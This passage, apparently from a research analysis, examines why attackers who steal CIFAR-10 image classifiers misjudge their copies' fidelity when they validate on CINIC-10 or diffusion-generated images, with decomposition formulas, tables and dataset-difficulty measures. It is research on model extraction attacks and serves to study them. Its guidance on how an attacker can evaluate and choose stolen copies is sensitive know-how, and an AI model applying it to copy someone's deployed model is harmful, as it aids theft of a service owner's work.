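The accuracy gap is larger than the fidelity gap at the other budgets too, for both kinds of data. On the CIFAR-10 test images, accuracy and fidelity are almost the same for these copies, so the difference comes from the validation images. With 45,000 CINIC-10 queries, the SimpleNet copy's fidelity on the validation images is 8.8 percentage points higher than its accuracy, so it must have repeated the target's mistake on at least 8.8% of them. On the generated images, accuracy is slightly higher than fidelity, so the overestimate is larger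 for accuracy than for fidelity.

Suppose an attacker will launch a rival service only if the copy is at least 80% accurate. With 45,000 CINIC-10 images labelled by SimpleNet, the attacker measures 67% and discards a copy that is 88% accurate. With the same number of generated images, the attacker measures 93% and launches a copy that is 79% accurate.

### When the attacker has the original data

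The researchers give no table of validation scores for the copies trained on CIFAR-10, but say that the validation and test scores are very similar. They report that after 1,000 queries, copies trained on generated images reached over 93% accuracy on held-out generated images, while copies trained on CIFAR-10 reached at most 82%. They describe the 82% as a validation score, but it corresponds to a test score in their own results.

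Oliynyk reports some of the missing numbers from tuning runs, namely the validation fidelity of all three substitute designs on all three collections, with SimpleNet as the target and 45,000 queries. The next table lists them beside the test fidelity of the finished copies.

| Substitute | Attacker's data | Validation fidelity, tuning run | Test fidelity, finished copy | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
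| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 92.34% | 91.71% | +0.6 |
| ResNet-18 | CINIC-10 | 75.62% | 87.83% | −12.2 |
| ResNet-18 | Artificial | 90.80% | 78.78% | +12.0 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 92.20% | 91.95% | +0.3 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | 74.80% | 88.49% | −13.7 |
| ResNet-34 | Artificial | 90.78% | 80.88% | +9.9 |
| SimpleNet | CIFAR-10 | 89.36% | 90.61% | −1.3 |
| SimpleNet | CINIC-10 | 74.60% | 86.38% | −11.8 |
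| SimpleNet | Artificial | 89.84% | 68.35% | +21.5 |

These gaps are approximate because the two scores come from different training runs, and the tuning runs stopped after 25 epochs. For ResNet-18, the shorter runs seem to give a good estimate of final validation fidelity. The finished copies scored 76.02% on CINIC-10 and 90.80% on generated images, within half a point of the tuning figures. The SimpleNet substitute started from random parameters and may have gained more from longer training, so its gaps are less certain.

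With original data, the gap is close to zero for all three designs, which supports the researchers' brief remark. For the other two collections, the gaps have the same signs as before, so the direction of the error does not seem to depend on using ResNet-18, at least for this target and budget. The size of the error can depend on the design. With generated images, the overestimate is more than twice as large for SimpleNet as for ResNet-34.

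When a ResNet-18 copies SimpleNet, the attacker's validation scores are nearly as high with generated images as with original ones, and about 16 points lower with CINIC-10. On the test images, however, fidelity is only about 4 points lower with CINIC-10 than with the original data, and 13 points lower with the generated images.

### Choosing the worse dataset

An attacker can choose the better of two copies without knowing their exact scores, as long as the better copy gets the higher validation score. If every copy's validation score were 12 points too low, the attacker would still choose correctly.

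The scores fail this weaker requirement when the attacker compares copies trained on different data. In all 15 combinations of target and budget, the copy trained on generated images has higher validation fidelity but lower test fidelity than the copy trained on CINIC-10. An attacker who picked the dataset with the higher validation score would therefore choose the worse copy every time. Accuracy gives the same result.

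The lowest validation fidelity with generated images is 88.66%, which is higher than the highest with CINIC-10, 83.48%. For the pre-trained target, an attacker would measure 95.50% after 1,000 queries with generated images and 83.48% after 45,000 queries with CINIC-10. If they kept the copy with the higher score, they would keep one with a real fidelity of 67.10% and discard one with 91.76%.

The 15 comparisons share three targets and one pair of datasets, so they are not independent. They show that the reversal persists across budgets and targets, but not how often it would occur with other datasets. The ranking on the test images has stronger support because it also held for the other two substitute designs. CINIC-10 gave the better copy in all 45 combinations of design, target and budget.

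This failure comes from scoring each copy on a different set of images. The 95.50% and the 83.48% can't be compared directly, just like marks from an easy exam and a hard one. An attacker who holds both collections could score both copies on the same images, but Oliynyk and colleagues did not report this comparison.

### Ranking the targets

An attacker might also copy several competing services and keep the copy that seems best. The attacker would score every copy on the same images, but would measure each copy's fidelity against the labels from its own target.

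With generated images and 45,000 queries, validation fidelity and validation accuracy both rank the copies of the three targets in the reverse of their order on the test images. The copy of the pre-trained ResNet-34 has the highest validation fidelity, at 97.50%, followed by the copy of the ResNet-34 trained from scratch at 92.94% and the copy of SimpleNet at 90.80%. On the test images, the copy of SimpleNet is the best at 78.78%, and the copy of the pre-trained model is the worst at 74.00%.

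The researchers were surprised that SimpleNet's labels produced better copies, because SimpleNet is the least accurate of the three targets on the generated images. The result is probably not an accident of one training run, because at 45,000 queries, ResNet-34 substitutes also had the highest test fidelity when they copied SimpleNet, and the lowest when they copied the pre-trained target. SimpleNet substitutes reached a fidelity of about 68% against each of the two targets trained from scratch, but only 51% against the pre-trained one.

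The order is not always reversed. At 1,000 queries, the validation scores rank the three targets correctly, but the test scores are so close (65.86% to 67.10%) that their order means little. At 5,000 and 10,000 queries, the validation ranking is partly right.

With CINIC-10, the attacker would rank the targets correctly at all five budgets. At 45,000 queries, both scores are lowest for the copy of SimpleNet and highest for the copy of the pre-trained ResNet-34. The validation score exaggerates the difference between the best and worst copies, which is 7.5 points by that score and 3.9 points in reality. The attacker would still make the right choice, even though the validation score is wrong by 8 to 12 points.

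### Deciding when to stop

An attacker who watches the validation score to decide whether more queries are worthwhile can go wrong with either kind of data.

For the pre-trained target and generated images, the ResNet-18 copy's validation fidelity rises from 96.46% at 5,000 queries to 97.10% at 20,000, while its test fidelity falls from 72.14% to 69.16%. The attacker would have paid for 15,000 more answers, seen a small improvement and ended up with a worse copy. A drop of 3 points is more than sampling error would usually produce with 10,000 test images. But it may be specific to these training runs, because the ResNet-34 copies improved steadily with the same data and target, from 67.09% to 71.84%. At 45,000 queries, the ResNet-18 copy had recovered to 74.00%.

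With CINIC-10, an attacker who watches validation accuracy could reasonably conclude that the copy has stopped improving, and stop too early. For the SimpleNet target, test accuracy rises from 83.48% at 10,000 queries to 85.21% at 20,000 and 87.59% at 45,000, while validation accuracy barely changes, at 66.99%, 66.49% and 67.24%. Validation fidelity would be a better guide, since it rises from 72.20% to 76.02% over the same range.

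## Why harder data gives too low a score and easier data too high a one

Fidelity counts an image if the substitute gives the same answer as the target, whether right or wrong. Substitutes copy correct answers much more reliably than mistakes, so fidelity tends to be lower on images that the target often gets wrong. This can explain why the attacker underestimates a substitute trained on CINIC-10. With generated images, the attacker overestimates fidelity because the substitute learns a narrow range of images and does much worse outside it.

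### Splitting fidelity into two rates

Let $a$ be the target's accuracy on the images used for scoring. Let $c$ be the share of the target's correct answers that the substitute matches, and $w$ the share of the target's mistakes that it repeats. The two models agree on a correct answer for a share $ac$ of the images, which is the joint accuracy, and on a wrong answer for a share $(1-a)w$. Together these make up the fidelity:

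$$\text{Fidelity} = ac + (1-a)w.$$

Suppose the retailer's classifier labels 90% of catalogue photographs correctly but only 70% of home snapshots. On both kinds of picture, the stolen copy matches 95% of the classifier's correct answers and 40% of its mistakes. Its fidelity is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 89.5% on the catalogue and 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 78.5% on the snapshots. An attacker who validates on snapshots would underestimate the copy's fidelity on the catalogue by 11 points, even though the copy matches correct answers and mistakes at the same rates on both sets.

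More generally, if $c$ and $w$ are the same on the validation and test images, subtracting one fidelity from the other gives

$$\text{Gap} = (a_{\text{val}} - a_{\text{test}})(c - w).$$

If $c$ is larger than $w$, the attacker underestimates the copy when the target is less accurate on the attacker's images and overestimates it when the target is more accurate on them.

Oliynyk and colleagues measured both rates on the CIFAR-10 test images. These substitutes had the same architecture as their targets and were trained on 45,000 original images.

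| Target | Correct answers matched ($c$) | Mistakes repeated ($w$) |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 94.83% | 43.57% |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | 98.44% | 21.13% |
| ResNet-34, pre-trained | 98.18% | 51.40% |

The two rates differ by 47 to 77 points. If they differed by 50 points, each 10-point drop in the target's accuracy on the attacker's images would lower the validation score by 5 points.

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) uses similar algebra to explain why classifiers lose accuracy on a new test set. It treats each test set as a mixture of easy and hard images and assumes that only the proportions change. It presents this as an illustration rather than a true account of the data. The assumption that $c$ and $w$ stay fixed may also be inaccurate, because a harder collection could contain different kinds of mistakes.

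### Why mistakes are harder to copy

A well-trained substitute can often give the correct answer without having seen a similar image, because that answer depends mostly on what the image shows. Mistakes depend more on the details of one model's training, such as its random starting parameters. Jagielski and colleagues found that even two copies trained in nearly the same way can differ. Oliynyk and colleagues argue that this randomness mainly affects how well a substitute learns the target's mistakes.

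The substitute may also see few of the target's mistakes during training. The attacker with CIFAR-10 apparently has the target's training images, and the target probably labels nearly all of those correctly. CINIC-10 should give the substitute more mistakes to learn from, and the published scores are consistent with this. They imply that a ResNet-18 substitute repeats 23% of SimpleNet's mistakes on the test images after training on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, but 43% after training on 45,000 CINIC-10 images. The rate is also higher with CINIC-10 for the other two targets. However, the CINIC-10 substitutes make more mistakes overall, so some of the extra matches may be coincidence.

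Similar training may also lead a substitute to repeat more of its target's mistakes. In the table above, the substitute repeated 21% of the mistakes when it was pre-trained and its target was not. In the other two pairs, where both models started from scratch or both were pre-trained, the rates were 44% and 51%. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that the shared training strategy caused the higher rates, but three pairs are too few to establish this.

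Agreement and accuracy are also linked for networks that never copied each other. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) compares pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers on the original test set and a newer one, and reports that agreement between two networks follows the same linear pattern across datasets as their accuracy. We would therefore expect some of the fall in fidelity on harder data from any two classifiers, including ones that learned from different labels.

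### Applying the formula to CINIC-10

The largest CINIC-10 attack on SimpleNet gives the formula a concrete test. On the CIFAR-10 test images, the target's accuracy is 91.76%, and the ResNet-18 substitute has a joint accuracy of 84.28% and a fidelity of 87.83%. The two rates are therefore

$$c = \frac{84.28}{91.76} = 91.85\%, \qquad w = \frac{87.83 - 84.28}{100 - 91.76} = 43.08\%.$$

These rates and those below are calculations from published scores, not results that Oliynyk and colleagues report. They also do not report how accurate the target is on CINIC-10. But if $c$ and $w$ are the same there, the observed validation fidelity of 76.02% implies an accuracy of

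$$a_{\text{val}} = \frac{76.02 - 43.08}{91.85 - 43.08} = 67.5\%.$$

To account for the whole gap of −11.8 points, SimpleNet would have to be about 24 points less accurate on CINIC-10 than on CIFAR-10, since the gap is this drop multiplied by the 48.8-point difference between $c$ and $w$. By the same calculation, the ResNet-34 trained from scratch would need an accuracy of 69.9%, and the pre-trained one 79.2%.

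Other researchers have found accuracy drops of about the size the formula requires. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Data Augmentation on Knowledge Distillation*, Das, Massa and colleagues (2020) trained five ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, a baseline and four that each used a different method of altering the training images. They then tested the classifiers on the 70,000 images in CINIC-10's test part that come from ImageNet. Accuracy was 23.8 to 25.4 points lower than on CIFAR-10, falling from 94.0% to 68.7% for one classifier, from 88.0% to 63.0% for another and from 95.4% to 71.6% for a third. The formula requires drops of 24.2 points for SimpleNet and 23.7 for the ResNet-34 trained from scratch.

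SimpleNet was not among those classifiers, but the size of the drop seems to depend little on a classifier's design. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 accuracies of 949 models trained on CIFAR-10. A straight line fitted to the rescaled accuracies explained 99.1% of the variation in CINIC-10 accuracy.

For the pre-trained ResNet-34, the formula requires a drop of only 17.9 points, smaller than any that Das and colleagues found. A smaller drop is plausible because this target was trained on ImageNet, the source of the CINIC-10 images in the attacker's collection, but no published score confirms it.

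*Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) reports a much lower accuracy for a small ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, which never exceeded 45% on CINIC-10's ImageNet images. If SimpleNet's accuracy were that low, the formula would predict a validation fidelity of 65%, 11 points below the observed score.

That result is unlikely to apply to SimpleNet. The substitute and the target gave the same answer on 76.02% of the validation images, so their accuracies differ by at most 24 points. The substitute's accuracy was 67.24%, which puts the target's between 43% and 91%. If the target's accuracy were 45%, the substitute would have to be right in more than nine out of ten disagreements, which is implausible for a model that learned from the target's labels. The ResNet-20 also transferred poorly in the other direction. When trained on CINIC-10's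 ImageNet images, it reached at most 55% on CIFAR-10, while even the weakest substitute design in the attack reached over 80% with 45,000 such images.

### What the formula leaves unexplained

A target accuracy of 67.5% fits the fidelity gap, but it does not prove that $c$ and $w$ are the same on both datasets. At that accuracy, the published validation scores would fit any $c$ from 82% to 99%, with a $w$ between 27% and 64%. On CINIC-10, the substitute could match fewer of the target's correct answers and repeat more of its mistakes, and the two changes could cancel out. The researchers could check this by counting both kinds of agreement on the validation images.

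The accuracy scores suggest that the substitute behaves differently on the two datasets. On the CIFAR-10 test images, it gives the true label for 40% of the images that SimpleNet gets wrong. If it behaved the same way on CINIC-10, its validation accuracy would be about 75%, but it is 67.24%. The same behavior on both datasets would therefore explain only 12.5 points of the 20.4-point gap in accuracy. To match the observed score, the substitute would have to correct only about 16% of SimpleNet's mistakes on CINIC-10.

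The labels may be part of the reason. *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10* (Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues, 2018) notes that CINIC-10's images are noisier than CIFAR-10's and often not cropped or centred on the object. Some also don't fit their class well, such as cows and goats labelled as deer. If both models call a cow a horse, they agree, but both are marked wrong. Images like these would make the accuracy gap larger than the fidelity gap.

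### The gap at smaller query budgets

The formula can also be checked at other query budgets, because the target's accuracy on the attacker's images does not depend on how many of them the attacker sends. The table below predicts the fidelity gap at each budget using a target accuracy of 67.5%, which was calculated from the largest attack (45,000 queries). The prediction for that attack therefore matches automatically, and only the other four rows test the formula.

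| Queries | $c$ on test images | $w$ on test images | Gap from the formula | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71.5% | 37.7% | −8.2 | −2.5 |
| 5,000 | 83.2% | 37.4% | −11.1 | −9.1 |
| 10,000 | 87.3% | 38.0% | −11.9 | −11.0 |
| 20,000 | 89.3% | 42.4% | −11.4 | −11.4 |
| 45,000 | 91.8% | 43.1% | −11.8 | −11.8 |

The formula correctly predicts that the gap grows mostly before 5,000 queries. As the substitute improves, it matches many more of the target's correct answers but only slightly more of its mistakes, so each image that the target gets wrong lowers fidelity by more. Between 10,000 and 45,000 queries, the predicted gaps are within a point of the observed ones.

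At 1,000 queries, however, the formula overstates the gap by almost 6 points. It also overstates it at that budget by 5.0 points for the ResNet-34 trained from scratch and 4.4 for the pre-trained one. This is probably because a substitute does better on images from the collection it trained on. With only 1,000 examples, it may rely heavily on features particular to CINIC-10, which helps on the validation images and partly offsets their difficulty. More varied examples would reduce this advantage. Oliynyk and colleagues did not test this explanation, but a similar advantage is far larger with generated images.

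### Why the formula fails for generated images

All three targets are slightly less accurate on the generated images than on CIFAR-10, so higher target accuracy doesn't explain the overestimate with those images. SimpleNet, for example, labels 88.46% of the generated validation images correctly, compared with 91.76% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

For the ResNet-18 copy of SimpleNet made with 45,000 generated images, the rates on the test images are $c = 82.5\%$ and $w = 37.5\%$. The formula then gives a validation fidelity of

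$$0.8846 \times 82.5\% + 0.1154 \times 37.5\% = 77.3\%.$$

The observed score is 90.80%. The formula predicts that the attacker will underestimate the copy's score by 1.5 points, but the attacker overestimates it by 12.0 points.

For these images, the target's accuracy is known, so the published scores show which rate changed. Let $F$ be the substitute's fidelity on the generated validation images, $A$ its accuracy and $J$ its joint accuracy. When the target is wrong, the substitute can repeat the mistake, which counts towards $F$, or give the true label, which counts towards $A$, but it can't do both. It follows that

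$$F + A \le 2J + (1 - a).$$

With $F = 90.80\%$, $A = 93.34\%$ and $a = 88.46\%$, joint accuracy must be at least 86.3%. The substitute therefore matches at least 97.5% of the target's correct answers on generated images, compared with 82.5% on the test images. The same calculation gives similar results for the other two targets.

| Target | Target's accuracy, test images | Target's accuracy, generated images | Correct answers matched, test images | Correct answers matched, generated images |
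|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 91.76% | 88.46% | 82.5% | at least 97.5% |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | 93.61% | 91.40% | 80.1% | at least 98.1% |
| ResNet-34, pre-trained | 97.14% | 96.78% | 75.1% | at least 99.2% |

The formula fails because it assumes that $c$ is the same on both sets of images. Without that assumption, the exact gap is

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Gap} = {} & (a_{\text{val}} - a_{\text{test}})(c_{\text{test}} - w_{\text{test}}) \\ & + a_{\text{val}}(c_{\text{val}} - c_{\text{test}}) \\ & + (1 - a_{\text{val}})(w_{\text{val}} - w_{\text{test}}).\end{aligned}$$

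For the SimpleNet target, the first line contributes −1.5 points, the second between 13.3 and 15.5, and the third between −2.0 and +0.2. The overestimate therefore comes almost entirely from the second line, which measures how much better the substitute matches correct answers on generated images than on real ones.

"Easier" data here means images that are easy for a copy trained on similar ones. After only 1,000 queries, the copy of SimpleNet matches at least 96% of the target's correct answers on generated images, but 69% on the CIFAR-10 test images.

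### Recognisable images that cover too little

The copies may have learned so little about real images because the generated ones were too alike. Oliynyk and colleagues used a single prompt, such as "cat photo" or "truck photo", for all the images of some classes, and the generator tended to repeat itself. "Bird photo" produced birds of the same size and colour, and "airplane" always produced the same type of aircraft in the air. The researchers responded by naming more than 30 kinds of bird and replacing "airplane" with "plane", which also produced aircraft on the ground.

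They also used negative prompts, which list what the generator should avoid. For every class, these excluded cropped objects, partial views and blurry backgrounds, and for cats, dogs and birds they also excluded close-ups and pictures with several animals. This prevents many faulty images, but real photographs often have the excluded features. A substitute could learn to recognise a whole cat against a sharp background and still fail on a cat half hidden behind a chair. The attacker would not see this failure in validation, because the validation images come from the same prompts as the training images.

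Researchers had seen this problem before diffusion models were common. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, trained classifiers on generated images and tested them on real ones. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained on real images reached 92.58% accuracy, while one trained on images from BigGAN, then a leading generator, reached 71.87%. The best of the four generators they tested on CIFAR-10 gave 76.35%. They labeled each generated image with the class they had asked the generator to produce, so the drop can occur without any target model.

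They also varied how diverse the generated images were. BigGAN turns random numbers into pictures, and restricting those numbers to a smaller range tends to make the pictures look better but more alike. As they tightened this restriction on images for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the classifier's accuracy on real photographs fell from 42.65% to 5.11%. Meanwhile, the Inception Score, a common measure of image quality, rose from 109 to 339, slightly above the 332 for real photographs, so an attacker who chose images by that score would have picked the worst training data.

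Poor image quality probably explains less of the loss. Ravuri and Vinyals passed real ImageNet photographs through another generator, VQ-VAE-2, which compressed and redrew them. A classifier trained on the redrawn photographs reached 69.90% accuracy, compared with 73.09% for one trained on the originals. Small flaws in how a generator draws an image therefore lowered accuracy by only about 3 points when the scenes came from real photographs.

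Ravuri and Vinyals also describe an earlier method that evaluates generated images with two tests. The first trains a classifier on real images and tests it on generated ones, which shows roughly whether the generated images are recognisable. The second trains a classifier on generated images and tests it on real ones, which shows roughly whether the generated images cover the variety in the real data. The CIFAR-10 attack includes both tests. The targets, trained on real images, label most of the generated images as intended, but copies trained on the generated images do much worse on real ones. The generated images are therefore mostly recognisable but leave out much of what CIFAR-10 contains.

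Newer generators may cover more than the 2019 ones, but the attack itself used a later diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, and the drop remained. A SimpleNet substitute trained from scratch on SimpleNet's labels reached 67% accuracy with 45,000 generated images and 90% with the same number of CIFAR-10 images. This is not a fair comparison with BigGAN, which learned to imitate CIFAR-10 directly, whereas Stable Diffusion had only the prompts to indicate what the task looked like.

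### A limit on the size of the gap

Learning theory offers a more general way to compare scores from two distributions. Let $V$ be the distribution of the attacker's data and $O$ that of the original data. Miller and colleagues describe classical results of the form

$$\lvert \text{acc}_V(h) - \text{acc}_O(h) \rvert \le d(V, O),$$

where $\text{acc}_V(h)$ and $\text{acc}_O(h)$ are the accuracies of a model $h$ on the two distributions, and $d(V, O)$ is a distance between them. One such distance, total variation, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If home snapshots show a cluttered background 60% of the time and catalogue photographs 5% of the time, the total variation distance is at least 55 points.

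That distance can be very large even when the differences hardly affect a classifier. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, use a distance that depends on the classifiers under consideration. For a two-class task and a family of classifiers $\mathcal{H}$, their bound is

$$\varepsilon_O(h) \le \varepsilon_V(h) + \tfrac{1}{2} d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(V, O) + \lambda.$$

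Here $\varepsilon_O(h)$ is the classifier's error rate on the original data, which the attacker wants to know, and $\varepsilon_V(h)$ is its error rate on the attacker's data. The distance $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often the pair disagrees on $V$ and how often it disagrees on $O$. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest total error on the two distributions that a single classifier in the family can achieve. It is large when no classifier in the family does well on both, for example because people labelled the two collections by different rules.

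The middle term applies directly to model stealing, because the target and the substitute are a pair of classifiers and fidelity is one minus the rate at which they disagree. If both belong to the family, validation fidelity and test fidelity differ by at most half the distance. This bound holds for any number of classes. It does not require $\lambda$, because fidelity does not depend on the true labels.

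The attacker cannot tell from the bound whether the score is too high or too low, because the distance from $V$ to $O$ is the same as the distance from $O$ to $V$. If half the distance is 15 points and the attacker measures a fidelity of 76%, the test score could be anywhere from 61% to 91%. Miller and colleagues similarly criticize these bounds for limiting how far two accuracies can differ without predicting any trend within that limit. In the attacks on SimpleNet with 45,000 queries, the gap was −11.8 points with CINIC-10 and +12.0 with generated images, and both gaps would satisfy the same bound.

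## Is it difficulty or distance from the original data?

Oliynyk and colleagues attribute the errors in the attacker's score to the complexity of the attacker's data. But CINIC-10 and the generated images also differ from CIFAR-10 in where the pictures came from and how varied they are, and either difference could distort the score.

### How the study ranked the datasets

Oliynyk and colleagues inferred that CINIC-10 is more complex from the copies' lower scores on it, and concluded that attackers with more complex data tend to underestimate their copies. This is partly circular. If "more complex" means that the validation score falls below the test score, no experiment could show a more complex dataset leading to an overestimate.

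The study's claim that more complex data train better copies has a related problem. Suppose copies trained on two collections both reach a validation fidelity of 80%, but one scores 90% on the original data and the other 70%. By the study's criterion, the first collection is harder than the original data and the second is easier, whatever the pictures look like, so a collection can count as complex just because its copy does well on the original data.

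To avoid this, a researcher would have to rank the datasets by difficulty before training any copies, so that the results could show the claim to be false.

### Overlap between classes

The oldest measures of difficulty describe how the classes lie relative to each other. Lorena, Garcia and colleagues survey these measures in *How Complex is your classification problem?* (2018) and credit a 2002 paper by Ho and Basu with founding the approach. Ho and Basu trace difficulty to classes that cannot be distinguished using the data, too few examples for the number of features, and complicated boundaries between classes.

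One measure, called N3, finds each image's nearest neighbour in the dataset and checks whether the two have the same label. With $y_i$ for the label of image $i$ and $y_{\text{NN}(i)}$ for its neighbour's label,

$$N3 = \frac{\lvert\lbrace i : y_{\text{NN}(i)} \neq y_i \rbrace\rvert}{n}.$$

N3 is the share of images whose nearest neighbour shows a different object. If this is true of 150 out of 1,000 home snapshots, N3 is 15%. A related measure, N1, links all the images into a tree with the smallest total length and counts those linked to an image of another class. Both can be computed without a target model, but they require true labels and the distance between every pair of images, which is about a billion distances for 45,000 images.

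Pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity between photographs. Two pictures of the same mug on different backgrounds may be farther apart than pictures of a mug and a lamp against the same background. A researcher could instead compare the features that a trained network extracts, but the result would depend on that network's training. A network trained on ImageNet might make CINIC-10 look too easy, because most of CINIC-10 comes from ImageNet.

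Lorena and colleagues also warn that wrong labels raise N1, so the cows labelled as deer in CINIC-10 would count as complexity. N1 can be high even for classes that a straight line separates, if images near the boundary are closer to the other class than to their own.

### Intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to describe how the images in a collection vary. Photographs of one mug on a turntable differ only in angle, so their dimension is 1, however many pixels they have. If the lighting also varies in brightness, the dimension is 2.

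Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimate it from the distances between neighbouring images. Let $r_j$ be the distance from an image to its $j$-th nearest neighbour. With $k$ neighbours, the estimated dimension $\hat d$ around that image follows from

$$\frac{1}{\hat d} = \frac{\log(r_k/r_1) + \log(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \log(r_k/r_{k-1})}{k-1}.$$

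In a high-dimensional set of images, the neighbours are all at similar distances, so the logarithms are small and the estimate is large. Pope and colleagues average the inverses of these estimates over all images and invert the result. The method assumes that images are independent and evenly spread within each small neighbourhood. It needs no labels, so an attacker could use it without sending any queries.

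The estimate is 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on $k$. Pope and colleagues also compared random pairs of classes after shrinking all the images to CIFAR-10's size, and found estimates of 11 to 18 for CIFAR-10 and 15 to 22 for ImageNet. This suggests that CINIC-10 would have a higher estimate than CIFAR-10, but they did not measure it.

They also found that networks usually need more examples to learn from higher-dimensional data. However, the measure ignores the labels, and these can make a task much harder. CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, has an estimated dimension of 11 to 23, slightly below that of CIFAR-10. Yet the best classifiers at the time reached 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 99.4% on CIFAR-10. The estimates also depend on the method. Three alternative methods gave 7, 11 and 96 for CIFAR-10.

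### Usable information

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, measure difficulty relative to a family of models $\mathcal{V}$, such as all networks with the ResNet-18 design. They ask how much the input helps the best model in that family predict the label:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

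The first term is the model's uncertainty about the label without the input, and the second is its uncertainty with the input, both in bits. The more usable information a dataset has, the easier it is. Estimating usable information takes two training runs, one with the real inputs and one with blank inputs. The researcher then averages $-\log_2$ of the probability each model gives to the true label on held-out examples from the same distribution.

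With ten equally common classes, the uncertainty about the label without an image is $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. A classifier that always gave the true label a probability of 90% would leave 0.15 bits of uncertainty, so the images would hold 3.17 bits of usable information. If the probability were always 50%, they would hold 2.32 bits.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the measure on two text datasets for the same task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They found that the dataset covering more genres held less usable information for the language model BERT. CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 are a similar pair, with the same ten classes but different pictures.

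The models train on the dataset whose difficulty they measure, so low usable information in CINIC-10 would mean that its pictures are hard even for a network trained on them, not just unfamiliar to one trained on CIFAR-10. An attacker without true labels could use the target's answers instead, but would then be measuring how predictable those answers are, much as validation fidelity does.

### Hard pictures or unfamiliar ones

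A published benchmark allows a similar rough comparison. Darlow and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CINIC-10 with its own labels, and it misclassified 9.73% of the test images. One ResNet-18 that Das and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 misclassified 6.0% of CIFAR-10's test images. CINIC-10 therefore seems somewhat harder even without an attack. But the same CIFAR-10 classifier misclassified 31.3% of CINIC-10's ImageNet pictures, a far higher error rate than that of the network trained on CINIC-10.

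CIFAR-10 images make up two ninths of CINIC-10's test images. Even if Darlow and colleagues' network made no mistakes on those, its error on the ImageNet pictures would be

$$\frac{9.73\%}{7/9} = 12.5\%.$$

So the error of a network trained on suitable pictures rises from 6.0% on CIFAR-10 to at most 12.5% on the ImageNet pictures, an increase of up to 6.5 points. The error of the network trained on CIFAR-10 rises by 25.3 points. By this estimate, about a quarter of that increase comes from harder pictures, and the rest from training on a different collection.

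The split is approximate because the two teams trained their networks separately. CINIC-10's training set also has 90,000 images to CIFAR-10's 50,000, which probably lowered the error of networks trained on it. With equal training data, difficulty might account for a larger share.

The formula for the gap multiplies the change in the target's accuracy by the difference between two shares: the share of the target's correct answers that the copy matches and the share of its mistakes that the copy matches. In the largest attack on SimpleNet, these shares differ by 48.8 points, so a 6.5-point drop in accuracy would produce an underestimate of about 3 points. The observed underestimate is about 12 points. Difficulty shifts the score in the direction that Oliynyk and colleagues describe, but most of the underestimate probably comes from CINIC-10's distance from the pictures the target was trained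 on.

Results for the two ResNet-34 targets also suggest that distance from the original data matters. Both targets label the same CINIC-10 pictures, but attackers underestimate how well their copies work by about 8 points when the target was pre-trained on ImageNet and by about 12 when it wasn't. The pre-trained target's familiarity with ImageNet would explain the smaller error, although that target is also the better classifier on CIFAR-10.

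Distance from the original data can also make the validation score too high. A copy trained on pictures unlike the originals makes more mistakes on the originals, which lowers the test score. The target also makes more mistakes on the attacker's pictures when they are unlike the originals, which lowers the validation score. The drop in the test score seems to be larger with generated images, and the drop in the validation score with CINIC-10.

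Breadth may partly explain why some collections seem "harder" and others "easier". A copy trained on CINIC-10's busy scenes may learn most of what it needs for CIFAR-10, while a target trained on CIFAR-10 hasn't learned to classify some of those scenes. The generated images cover a narrower range, so the target can handle them but the copy learns too little from them. Nobody has tested this explanation on these collections, but measuring their intrinsic dimension would be a natural first step.

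### What CINIC-10 contains

CINIC-10 combines all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images with 210,000 ImageNet photographs that Darlow and colleagues shrank to the same size. They divided the 270,000 images into three equal parts.

| Part of CINIC-10 | CIFAR-10 training images | CIFAR-10 test images | ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 20,000 | 0 | 70,000 |
| Validation | 20,000 | 0 | 70,000 |
| Test | 10,000 | 10,000 | 70,000 |

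CINIC-10's file names record where each image came from, so the CIFAR-10 images are easy to remove. Oliynyk's thesis describes removing them. In the SaTML paper, Oliynyk and colleagues don't mention doing this or specify which part of CINIC-10 they used. But the two works appear to report the same experiments, so the attacker's collection probably contained only ImageNet images.

If the CIFAR-10 images had stayed in, they would have raised both the test and validation scores, because about 10,000 of the 45,000 training images would have been original data. The underestimate is the test score minus the validation score, so the two increases would have had opposite effects on it. The test score would have risen more with CINIC-10's test part, because about 5,000 of the attacker's training images would then have been the same pictures the researchers used for the final test.

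The published scores are consistent with the CIFAR-10 images having been removed from the CINIC-10 set. For all three targets, ResNet-18 copies trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images had higher test fidelity than those trained on 45,000 CINIC-10 images. With SimpleNet as the target, for example, the scores were 89.95% and 87.83%. If the CINIC-10 set had included 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 35,000 others, copies trained on it should have done about as well or better. This is weak evidence, because SimpleNet copies, which started from random parameters, did better with the larger set.

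In their later guidelines, Oliynyk and colleagues tell researchers to check whether the attacker's data share any images with the target's training or test data. They also list overlap between datasets as an open question.

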